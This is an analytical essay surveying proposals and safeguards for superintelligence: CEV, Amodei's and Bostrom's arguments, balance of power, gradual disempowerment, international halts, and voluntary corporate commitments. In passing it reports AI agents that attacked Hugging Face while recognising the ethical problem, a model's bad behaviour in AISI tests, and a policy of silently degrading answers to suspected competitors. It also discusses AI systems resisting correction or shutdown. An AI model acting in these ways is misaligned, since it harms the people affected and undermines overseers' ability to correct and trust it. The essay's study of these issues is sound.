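Yudkowsky's new proposal begins with the difference between what people ask for and what they want. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instructions but disappoint him. Yudkowsky calls this deeper want Fred's volition. Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we wish we were, and had grown up further together.

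The AI would model people's minds in enough detail to predict how their wishes would change under these conditions. It would then act on the wishes that these improved versions of us would strongly agree on. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. If it couldn't make reliable predictions, it would call its programmers or shut itself down.

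The obvious objection is the question of whose values the AI would follow. Yudkowsky's answer is everyone's. To defend it, he imagines that al-Qaeda is about to build a superintelligence and sincerely wants advice on how to avoid a terrible mistake. They wouldn't listen if he told them to adopt his values, but he could tell them to include everyone and to build something that would still work if their own values were wrong. They would want to give him the same advice. He also thought that rival groups would have less reason to fight over who builds the AI if its design favoured none of them.

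A majority could still be cruel. Yudkowsky accepts that if 80% of people turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might allow anyone with a computer to create minds and torture them. But he refuses to add a bill of rights, because he expects that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He instead suggests a Last Judge, who could only approve or reject the predicted outcome. Any good future, however, would contain things that horrify us, just as interracial marriage would have horrified many Americans in 1800. Yudkowsky doesn't resolve whether the judge should reject whatever seems monstrous, which could block moral progress, or be more tolerant, which might let through something that really is monstrous.

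He called the essay obsolete within two days of writing it. He realised he had confused a starting process, which finds out what humanity wants, with a nice world to live in. His rules about agreement belonged in the nice world, because in a starting process they could make the programmers' early mistakes too hard to correct. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* adds two bigger problems: the proposal is extremely difficult to implement, and human values may not converge.

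Yudkowsky's main concern later seems to have been the difficulty of implementing CEV. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he called this kind of system unworkable because our real values are far too complex for a first try at AGI to capture. He had given up on CEV as a plan for the first powerful AI, though not necessarily as an ideal.

### Compressing a century of medicine

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei predicts that powerful AI could give us the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years.

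Amodei claims that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology. A very small number of researchers make these discoveries, often repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or money. Many discoveries could also have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Since many discoveries don't depend on each other, a large number of AI researchers could work on them at the same time. Amodei guesses that this would make major discoveries at least ten times as frequent. He is even open to 1,000 years of progress happening in 5 to 10 years. But he is very sceptical of getting 100 years of progress in a single year, because cells and animals take time to grow and some experiments have to wait for the results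 of others.

He expects reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases, prevention of Alzheimer's, cures for most mental illness and a human lifespan of about 150 years. He also thinks cancer deaths could fall by 95% or more, and points out that they have been falling by about 2% a year for decades. If that continued for a century, the remaining share would be

$$0.98^{100} \approx 13\%$$

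A 95% reduction would take almost 150 years at that rate. Even a century of progress at the present rate would fall short of his prediction, so AI would have to find better treatments as well as find them sooner. That is possible, since he expects entirely new tools, but it makes the prediction bolder than it sounds.

Clinical trials are another obstacle. Amodei replies that they are slow mostly because most new drugs barely work, so it takes a huge study to detect any benefit. Regulators approved the COVID vaccines within nine months because the effect was large. This answer is good for a cancer drug that works quickly, but weaker for a treatment meant to let people live to 150, since nobody could confirm that for decades. Amodei thinks researchers might solve this by measuring reliable biological signs of ageing instead.

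Hardly any of the hoped-for medical progress requires near-absolute power. An AI that runs laboratories and treats willing patients doesn't have to defeat anyone, and several rival AIs could share the work. The medical promise is a reason to build very capable AI, but not to put one system in charge of the world.

Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to get a clear lead in powerful AI, use it for military superiority, and offer the benefits to countries that cooperate. Daily Maverick (2024) described the idea as using AI to make the West "stronger and scarier than its enemies", and found it almost convincing. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* suggested his vision might secure the long-term hegemony of Western democracies. His plan would leave elected governments in control, which is better than control by a single company or general. But most of the world's people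 couldn't vote for those governments, and a coalition strong enough to guarantee peace could also dictate terms to them.

Machines might still make many of the decisions. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) notes that Amodei, though deeply uncertain, considers an economy in which AI systems decide how to distribute resources to people. The post compares the image in the title of Amodei's essay, taken from a 1967 poem, to an AI benevolent dictator.

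### Life when nothing needs doing

If machines solve everything, people may have trouble finding anything worth doing. Bostrom wrote a book about this problem, *Deep Utopia* (2024), in which he treats the loss of jobs as only the shallow version. In the deep version, effort becomes unnecessary in the rest of life too. Someone who exercises to stay healthy could take a pill, and someone who gardens for the vegetables could get better ones from a machine. A robot might even be better than a parent at comforting a child. If technology gave people full control over their moods, they could also feel satisfied without achieving anything.

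Bostrom replies that a great deal would be left. People could have far more pleasure than now, and richer experiences of beauty and understanding. They could do things for their own sake and set themselves goals that require their own effort, as marathon runners do although a car would be faster. Some purposes also come from other people and from tradition, such as going to the wedding of a friend who wants you there, which a machine can't do for you.

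Bostrom's list is a good answer for people who enjoy games, art and company. It is less good for a doctor whose life has meaning because patients would die without her. She would lose something real, though her patients would still rather be well. The hope requires only that life in a solved world doesn't have to be empty, and the list supports that.

A harder question is whether people would still run their own lives. Yudkowsky wanted CEV to handle emergencies and then let humanity grow up. He thought a good future should have a few background rules that anyone could learn, without a machine optimising every detail. As people became wiser, their direct votes could gradually replace the AI's predictions. He also thought the AI shouldn't argue with people or show them its reasoning, because they might stop thinking for themselves and just ask the AI what they would have wanted.

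He pointed out that we already live under rules that nobody chose, such as the rule that everyone grows old and dies. A Sysop's rules would be much kinder. But a Sysop would decide every day what to allow us and could decide differently, whereas nobody decides that we age. People whose freedom depends on a machine's continued approval have less control over their future than people who could overrule the machine, even if it never interferes.

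### Whether power would corrupt a machine

Acton thought that power makes people worse. Yudkowsky argued in *Creating Friendly AI* that power corrupts humans because evolution favoured ancestors who used it for their own advantage, and that a machine without such ancestors wouldn't start abusing power just because it had some. He therefore saw no good reason why a friendly AI shouldn't race to superintelligence and the greatest power it could get. He made this conclusion conditional on power corrupting only humans, and said the AI would have to consider the question seriously for itself.

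He wrote this before language models existed. They could pick up the habits of rulers from human writing, despite having no evolutionary history of their own. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 also showed that a machine can recognise an ethical problem and carry on because its peers are doing so. This is a reason to doubt that good intentions would survive every situation, though it differs from the corruption Acton described.

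Even an incorruptible ruler can be wrong. Human dictators often make bad decisions because people are afraid to tell them the truth. A superintelligence would probably be much better informed, so a benevolent one might avoid many of the disasters that human autocrats have caused. But no one could force it to reconsider its aims. Bostrom argues that a friendly system would stay friendly, and by the same reasoning, a system with slightly wrong aims would keep them.

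Yudkowsky replies that the correction can be built into the goal, so that CEV would replace itself or shut down if our extrapolated selves didn't want it. This would protect us if the system accurately predicted what those selves would want, but it would be relying on its own predictions. An ordinary off switch doesn't depend on the system's judgement. However, a system that people can switch off whenever they like no longer has near-absolute power, so the safest kind of benevolent ruler is one that doesn't have full control.

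### How much a small moral error could cost

The philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse argue in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) that even a future nearly everyone would call wonderful might miss most of the value it could have had. They use "eutopia" to mean a future close to the best we could achieve. For example, people in a world of peace, freedom and abundance might be wrong about whether their computers can suffer. If most minds in that world run on computers, that one mistake could matter more than everything people there get right.

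One of their models treats the value of the future as a product of many factors, such as how happy people are and how well society treats new kinds of minds. Suppose there are 20 factors, and a civilisation gets 90% of the best possible result on each. It then achieves only

$$0.9^{20} \approx 12\%$$

of the possible value. If it did perfectly on 19 factors and got zero on the last, the total would be zero.

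The result depends on multiplying the factors. If they were added instead, scoring 90% on each would give 90% overall, and failing completely on one of 20 would still leave 95%. Some moral views are also easier to satisfy, such as the view that once everyone alive has an excellent life, a larger or even happier civilisation would add little. By that standard, a peaceful world with good medicine might already be close to the best. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss such views, but think that a near-best future is still a narrow target on most plausible views.

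Their argument is a particular problem for a single powerful system, because such a system could repeat the same mistake everywhere and preserve it. The problem would be smaller if the system postponed permanent decisions and gave people time to improve their moral views, which is roughly what Yudkowsky wanted from CEV. But someone would still have to choose which people to include and how to extrapolate their wishes, and small errors in those choices could do as much harm as small errors in a list of values.

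### The gamble for people alive today

Someone who accepts all these doubts might still think superintelligence is worth a very high risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure ageing and nearly all disease. He deliberately considers only the interests of people who already exist.

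He assumes that without superintelligence they have an average of 40 years left. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries die at a rate of about 0.07% a year. If everyone could stay that healthy permanently, they would live for another 1/0.0007 ≈ 1,400 years on average. Suppose launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately. It increases life expectancy if

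$$(1 - x) \times 1400 > 40, \qquad x < 1 - \frac{40}{1400} \approx 97\%$$

Bostrom also examines other assumptions about how long people would live and how much they value distant years. Applying some of them to the same choice, between launching now and never launching, gives quite different limits:

| Assumption | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years of life, all equally valuable | 97% |
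| Each extra year is worth somewhat less than the one before | 93% |
| Future years discounted at 3% a year | 44% |
| Success adds only 20 years of life | 33% |

The discount affects the 1,400-year case most. At 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about 5% as much as a year now, so most of the extra centuries hardly matter.

In practice people can also wait, and Bostrom doesn't recommend launching at 97% risk if waiting would make the system safer. In his simple model, about one person in 40 dies during each year of delay. If the risk is now 20%, waiting a year is worth it if safety research can cut the risk below about 18%. He expects that research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to develop the system quickly, then pause for a few months or years before releasing it fully. He warns that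 a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

The simple sum leaves out future generations. Giving 8 billion people another 1,360 years each would add about 10<sup>13</sup> years of life. Huemer's modest future, a million years at today's population, contains about 8 × 10<sup>15</sup>. If those years count equally, the whole gain for people alive today would justify an extra extinction risk of only about 0.14%. In the online forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom noted that he had set future generations aside, and that anyone deciding what is best overall would have to consider them. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, an earlier essay, concluded that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent.

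Counting only expected years of life also leaves out other things people want. Many parents would refuse a gamble that would probably kill their children, even if it raised everyone's life expectancy. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one participant defended the paper by saying its view might be one component of a fuller ethics, and agreed that people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Fairness matters too. Killing 97% of people for certain and giving the rest 1,400 years would produce an average of 42 years each, which is more than 40, but hardly anyone would consider that acceptable.

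The simple sum has only two outcomes, immediate death and a long, healthy life. A third possibility is a long life under a regime so cruel that each year is as bad as a normal year is good. If *y* is the probability of that, the condition becomes

$$(1 - x - y) \times 1400 - y \times 1400 > 40, \qquad x + 2y < 97\%$$

A 20% chance of such a regime lowers the highest acceptable risk of extinction from 97% to 57%. Life extension makes the regime worse, because its victims would suffer for centuries.

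In *Full Speed Ahead* (2026), the mathematician Olle Haggstrom calls the case for rushing abhorrent in the present circumstances. He had already said he felt "extremely uneasy" about politicians taking one of Bostrom's older arguments literally as a guide to policy, and he thinks this applies even more to Bostrom's new paper. Bostrom's narrow focus is legitimate as long as readers remember that it is narrow, but a leader looking for a reason to go ahead may forget.

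Such a leader might also have selfish reasons. Bostrom points out that, by this calculation, the old and the sick should prefer an earlier launch than the young and healthy. Someone with ten years left who cared only about living longer should accept any risk below 99.3%. If that person controlled the most advanced AI project, everyone else would have to take the same risk.

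## The hope that power stays divided or is never created

A leader who takes Bostrom's gamble takes it on behalf of everyone. Some people hope to prevent this by keeping power divided among several actors, human or machine, so that none can dominate the rest or decide alone. This is called a multipolar outcome. Others hope that nobody will build a superintelligence until it is safe and the public has accepted it. It may be hard to have both, because many independent developers are harder to stop than one, and an authority that could stop them all would itself be very powerful.

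### A balance of power

Ball fears that AI will free rulers from needing soldiers and taxpayers, and he wants a balance of power in which no actor or small group can dominate the rest. He borrows the idea from the American founders, who compared government to Newton's solar system, where the sun has far more pull than any moon but the bodies keep one another in their orbits. He doesn't want power spread as thinly as possible, because he thinks a world where any malicious person could easily harm millions would be as badly balanced as one where a few companies ran the economy.

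He sets out six principles. People should keep their autonomy in using AI, even at some cost to security and growth, and should answer for any misuse. Governments should act collectively only against a small class of serious risks, and as narrowly as possible. The law should help individuals and small organisations where it can, and human institutions should continue to direct world affairs.

The last principle is "bounded legibility". When an AI system does something that could injure bystanders or damage their property, someone must be able to trace the act to a responsible person or organisation. In many other settings, people should be able to use AI anonymously. For example, an agent that orders DNA from a laboratory might have to identify its owner, but a person could ask an AI about politics without giving their name.

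Ball admits that these principles conflict, and he hasn't yet explained how to balance them. A government that can trace dangerous acts could gradually count more acts as dangerous. The proposal describes a reasonable goal, but it doesn't yet include a way to keep a president or a leading company within its limits.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, also wrote in August 2026 about finding the right balance of power. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) quotes his view that the best path is "delivering superintelligence to everyone". But having access to a superintelligence is different from controlling it. If a billion people used one in Meta's data centres, each could do more than before, but Meta could still cut them off or change what the system told them.

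In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski makes a similar complaint about the leading companies. His example is an Anthropic policy under which its AI could silently give worse answers to people who seemed to be using it to train a competitor. Anthropic withdrew the policy after criticism, but Konwinski objects that the company thought the decision was its to make. He wants a publicly and philanthropically funded research commons where scientists can work on the most advanced models without joining a company, so that more outsiders can find mistakes. He concedes that the commons couldn't match the largest companies' budgets, so it would be better at scrutinizing them than at counterbalancing their power.

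### Making defence easier

A balance of power is easier to keep when attacking is hard. In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, therefore argues for speeding up technologies that help more with protection than with destruction, as long as they don't give more power to a central authority. He thinks free societies do best when defence is easy, because otherwise people live in constant danger of catastrophe, or somebody offers to protect them and stays in charge for good.

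He illustrates this with a pandemic in 2042. Waste-water tests and public data have already stopped two earlier outbreaks. This time, people carry pocket air testers that can detect the new virus within a day or so of its sequencing, buildings filter their air, and about 60% of people put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected. Suppose each case would normally lead to three more. If the filters halve this to 1.5, and the precautions stop 60% of the remaining infections, each case leads to only

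$$3 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.6$$

new ones, and the outbreak dies out. Nobody has to monitor or punish the people who ignored the advice.

Buterin expects that an AI trying to take over would hack computers, release a plague, or persuade people to trust it and distrust one another. Secure software, clean air and better ways to check claims would make these attacks harder. These defences are attractive because they work whether the attacker is an AI, a dictator or a terrorist. But a tool that helps engineers find and fix security flaws will also help hackers find them, and defenders have to protect everything while an attacker can choose one weak point.

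The defences would also take time to build. Buterin found especially compelling the criticism of his earlier writing that people won't finish them if AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three. He suggests making people legally liable for the harm their AI does, which would push companies to invest in safety early. He would also consider holding liable the owners of equipment that an AI takes over in a catastrophic attack, to give everyone a reason to secure their machines. He acknowledges that liability wouldn't apply to armies, which he considers the most likely source of a disaster. It is also a weak deterrent against the very worst outcomes, because there might be no survivors to sue and no company could pay for the damage.

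### One project or several

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson ask whether Western countries should merge their efforts to build AGI. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

A single project would have no Western rivals to race against. Racing can make developers neglect safety, since competitors can catch up while they run tests. Leads are now so short that a developer could lose its lead entirely by spending a few extra months on testing. But competitors also have reasons to examine each other's systems and to attract customers with safer products. Hadshar and Davidson think regulation could limit the worst of the racing without a merger.

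The effect on China is harder to predict. By pooling its chips, the United States might gain a longer lead, which would let it slow down just before superintelligence, when extra care would be most valuable. But China might respond by pooling its own resources, trying harder to steal the American system, or blockading Taiwan. A government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China might also find slowing down politically difficult.

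A single project could also be either more secure or less secure than several. It would have fewer systems to protect and more help from the government, but it would be a much more tempting target.

The clearest difference between having one AI project and having several is in power. With several, rivals have the expertise to notice if one has built secret loyalties into its AI, and competition forces them to sell good systems to everyone else. A single project would face neither pressure and would probably work more closely with the government. Market rules and independent oversight could help, but they would be policies that the project might drop once it was powerful enough.

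Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that a merger would probably be bad, mainly because it concentrates power. They acknowledge that they could be wrong if several projects are impossible to secure or if regulation fails to control the race. They also put the risk of disaster from misaligned AI below 10%, which is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who thinks the risk is much higher could reasonably conclude the opposite.

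They think the design of the projects matters more than their number. A single project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then share its models with companies that would adapt and sell them. If there were several projects, the law could require the leading one to sell its competitors the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of any system built with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. Forethought has also looked at a project shared between governments, in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), but describes that as work in progress.

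### A vulnerable world

Bostrom offers a general reason to doubt that divided power is safe. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large facilities, but nobody knew this in advance. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear weapon at home from ordinary materials.

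Suppose that one person in 100 million would use such a weapon. With 8 billion people, that is 80 attackers. If the police stop each of them with 99% probability, independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.99^{80} \approx 55\%$$

The police would have to be 99.99% reliable to bring this below 1%.

Bostrom also describes how devastation could happen without a madman. If two states could each safely destroy the other by striking first, both might feel forced to attack even though neither wanted war. He hypothesizes, without claiming to know, that at some level of technology devastation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, police can't reliably prevent crimes, no global authority can reliably settle disputes, and people have widely varying motives.

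The remedies he discusses are extremely effective policing and strong global government. In one scenario, everyone wears a "freedom tag" that constantly uploads video and sound for machines to interpret. Buterin mentions this scenario and replies that the centre is often itself a source of risk. For instance, he complains that the World Health Organization took years to accept that Covid spreads through the air. A world with freedom tags could also become a regime that nobody can remove.

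Buterin's reply is convincing if defences such as filters and secure software can stop nearly every attack, because then people don't need the tags. But some dangerous inventions may have no cheap defence, and there is still none against a large nuclear attack.

### Weighing accidents against abuse

The urn also works as a picture of AI development, with each project as a separate draw. More projects mean more chances of an accident, while fewer mean more power for whoever controls them. Suppose a single developer has a 5% risk of a catastrophic accident and a 20% risk that somebody abuses its power catastrophically. The chance of at least one of these is

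$$1 - 0.95 \times 0.80 = 24\%$$

With five developers, each has the same 5% accident risk, but because they check one another, the risk of abuse is only 2% overall:

$$1 - 0.95^5 \times 0.98 \approx 24\%$$

The two arrangements come out almost exactly equal. Small changes in the assumptions break the tie in either direction:

| Assumptions | One developer | Five developers |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 24.0% | 24.2% |
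| Accident risk is 2% each | 21.6% | 11.4% |
| Accident risk is 10% each | 28.0% | 42.1% |
| Racing raises the accident risk of each of the five to 8% | 24.0% | 35.4% |
| Good oversight halves the single developer's abuse risk | 14.5% | 24.2% |
| The five depend on the same safety method | 24.0% | 11.5% |

The last row drops the assumption that accidents are independent. Suppose everyone uses the same method to align their AI, the method has a 10% chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, each developer has a separate 50% chance of an accident. Each developer's overall risk is still 5%, but accidents tend to happen together, so the chance of at least one among five developers is only 9.7%, compared with 22.6% if the risks were independent. Real developers use similar methods and hire from the same small group of people, so treating their risks as independent probably exaggerates the danger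 of having several developers.

Whether a single developer is the worse choice depends heavily on the risk of an accident. If that risk is 1% per developer, the single developer is worse once its risk of abuse exceeds about 6%. If it is 10% per developer, the threshold rises to about 36%. Nobody has measured any of these probabilities.

The calculation also treats every accident as final. If the other four developers' systems could contain half of all accidents, the total for five would fall to 13.7%. It also counts accidents and abuse as equally bad, although an accident might kill everyone while some tyrannies eventually end. The sums can't settle which arrangement is better, but they show that anyone sure of the answer must be confident about several numbers that are very hard to know.

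### Losing influence without a takeover

People might lose control even without an accident or anyone abusing an AI system. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states mostly serve people because they need people. Households account for about 70% of spending in the United States, and wages for about 60% of income. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because somebody needs their work.

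If AI does the work better and more cheaply than people, companies that insist on human workers and managers will lose to those that don't. People will have less reason to spend years learning skills that a machine may soon have, which will make them easier to replace. States face similar pressure, because a country that relies on human officials and soldiers may fall behind one that doesn't.

People could lose economic power and still feel prosperous for a long time. Suppose they earn 60 in an economy of 100. If the economy grows to 4,000 and their share falls to 3%, they earn 120. They are twice as rich, but they direct only 3% of all spending, down from 60%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute when people can't meet their basic needs. If AI-run companies bid up the prices of land, energy and food threefold, people's 120 buys only two-thirds as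 much of them as their original 60 did.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the problem would remain even if governments taxed the machines and paid everyone an income, because people would depend on the state for their living while the state would no longer depend on their taxes. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and the new laws could make them richer still.

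Several companies and states could check one another while none of them needed ordinary people, which is a serious problem for the idea of a balance of power. Aligning each AI system with its owner wouldn't necessarily help. A manager whose honest AI adviser warned her about the whole trend might still replace her staff with AI because her competitors were replacing theirs.

The argument is weaker on why people would let it continue. They would still have votes for some time, and mass unemployment tends to make voters angry. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that such scenarios assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. A political backlash could interrupt that progress, especially if it came while governments still needed people. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the economy AI controls, which might give warning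 in time, but they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

### Waiting until it is safe

Someone who thinks each attempt to build superintelligence has a 90% chance of a fatal accident would see little difference between one developer and five, and would prefer that nobody tried. With the same risks of abuse as before, the chance of disaster is 92% with one developer and almost 100% with five.

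In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technology, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Its signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

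The two conditions are reasonable, but the statement includes no way to tell when they are met. Scientists may be unable to agree that a superintelligence is safe until they have one to study, in which case the ban would be permanent. Developers also may not be able to tell in advance whether their next model would be superintelligent.

Amodei asked for less in his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it moves, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for others, and Giella quotes Altman's promise that OpenAI would also admit them with "employee-like access". Such evaluators could tell the public what a company is doing, but they couldn't necessarily stop it. Coordinating the industry's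 pace is harder, because a company that slows down alone may lose its position, and competitors who agree to slow down together may break competition law.

On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, joined the warnings about superintelligence and rejected a "handover" of society to AI. An Anthropic mathematician had just claimed that Claude helped him prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics, though nobody had yet checked the proof. In a post quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, Wang wrote that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control over AI that improves itself without limits, or over a system a thousand times smarter than they are in every field. He also called it lazy to treat superintelligence as inevitable.

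Wang didn't say that Meta would slow down. Common Dreams quotes Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, who agreed with much of the post but pointed out that it offered no alternative. Fithian would immediately stop training new frontier models and negotiate with China to make the halt international. Wang mentioned Zuckerberg's call for companies to use the vast majority of their computing power to serve customers, not to make AI that improves itself. This is more specific, but a limit set as a share of computing power rises as the company adds more. If Meta reserved 10% of its chips for self-improvement and its total doubled every year, it would have eight times as many chips for self-improvement after three years.

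Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want firmer limits. In September they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would prohibit superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a government department to oversee the technology.

### How a halt could work

A ban in one country would leave everyone else free to continue. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the computing power used to train AI and prohibit research leading towards superintelligence. Because the parties wouldn't trust each other, they would track AI chips and verify how people use them.

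Limits like this count arithmetic operations. Take 10,000 chips that can each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, working at 40% of capacity for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds:

$$10{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 2{,}600{,}000 \approx 10^{25}$$

If the limit were 10<sup>24</sup>, this cluster would reach it in about three days. A secret cluster of 1,000 chips would need only a month, so inspectors would have to account for nearly every large batch of chips. The limit would also weaken as methods improved. If the computing power needed for a given result halved every year, the parties would have to cut the limit to an eighth in three years to keep it equally strict. The proposal itself warns that new development methods could undermine it.

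Buterin prefers an emergency brake, which he would use only if liability weren't enough. It would aim to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips would contain a component that lets them run only if they receive weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The signatures would be the same for every chip, so nobody could keep one army's machines running while stopping everyone else's.

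That is a clever answer to the problem of armies exempting themselves, and the brake would hardly affect developers until someone used it. But it would give each of the three bodies a great deal of power over others, because any one of them could shut down most of the world's AI by refusing to sign. Buterin also regards the brake as temporary, since what needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later.

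### Arguments against restraint

The most direct objection is that people would die because of the delay. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to surgery for a fatal condition. Buterin also thinks that technology and economic growth have done so much good that the harm from delaying them is hard to overstate. This objection is strongest against a long or permanent ban, since Bostrom himself often favours a pause before full release.

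Another common argument is that if the United States stops, China will get there first. Buterin argues more generally that slowing down is unstable because whoever cheats most successfully gets ahead, but he accepts that limits on nuclear weapons have worked so far. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety company and supports a temporary global pause, told Common Dreams that China is also worried about existential risk and that giving up on international policy early is a "loser attitude". He seems right that nobody should assume a treaty is impossible before trying, although a treaty on software would be harder to verify than one on missiles.

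Ball had a different objection before he joined OpenAI. He told Robert Wiblin in an interview that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive", responding to problems that people already feel, even though he thought some form of superintelligence was very likely within 20 years. Rules written too early do often miss their targets. Buterin notes that a 2024 Californian bill applied mainly to models costing more than $100 million to train, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained a very strong model for about $6 million. But a reactive approach fails if the first disaster leaves people unable to respond.

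Some critics think the warnings distract from existing abuses. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein said there is no risk of superintelligence and that the danger comes from the "technofascists" who control the software. Surveillance and automated weapons don't require superintelligence, so she is right that banning only superintelligence would leave a good deal of dangerous power untouched. Her confidence that superintelligence isn't coming is much harder to justify in a year when AI has improved so quickly.

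### Written safeguards

No treaty or American law of this kind was in force in early December 2026. For now, much depends on documents that companies have written or signed voluntarily.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promises to avoid uses of AGI that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It also promises to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to AGI first. The second promise addresses racing directly, but OpenAI decides whether a rival qualifies, so it can always conclude that none does. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained conditions that give its wider mission some legal backing, including a safety committee that can halt the release of a model. Ball's principles appeared on an OpenAI blog as his own views, so they don't add to the company's promises.

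In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 and used in training, Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that seizing power has always required, and to refuse to help with illegitimate attempts, even if Anthropic asks. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power by fair means such as elections or by fraud and force, whether courts and the press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. Helping a group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society is one of the few things Claude must never do, whatever its instructions.

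If this training worked, it would restore some of the protection that disobedient soldiers used to provide. But Anthropic can rewrite the constitution, which covers its generally available models, so specialised ones may follow other rules. The constitution also tells Claude not to sabotage Anthropic's efforts to correct or retrain it. This is sensible, since a misaligned AI that resisted correction would be very dangerous, but it means that a determined leadership could retrain a model that refused its orders. Training also does not always work, as the behaviour of Anthropic's Mythos 5 showed in AISI's tests.

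The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 covers more companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that it came with an executive order and that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The task force responsible for the accord adopted its charter in October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

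On 3 December officials met the signatories, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. They set these dates:

- by 31 December 2026, each company forms an internal team, hires an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announces a process for checking that models don't get into computer systems in unexpected ways
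- by 31 January 2027, each company has minimum standards for its internal controls, and aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the Accord as "nonbinding", so a company that misses a deadline may face only embarrassment. An auditor also has some reason to please the company that hired it.

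| Text | Main promise about power or control | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | Avoid uses that concentrate power unduly | OpenAI's board, with some legal backing from two states |
| Anthropic's constitution | Claude refuses to help with illegitimate power grabs | Anthropic, through training |
| White House Accord | Companies monitor and audit their models | The companies themselves, with pressure from the White House |

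The Accord's dates are useful because outsiders can check whether the companies meet them. The announced milestones deal with models that do things their owners didn't intend, such as the agents that attacked Hugging Face. None of them covers a model that obediently helps a company or a president seize power, and the government that oversees the Accord would be among those most likely to misuse such a model.
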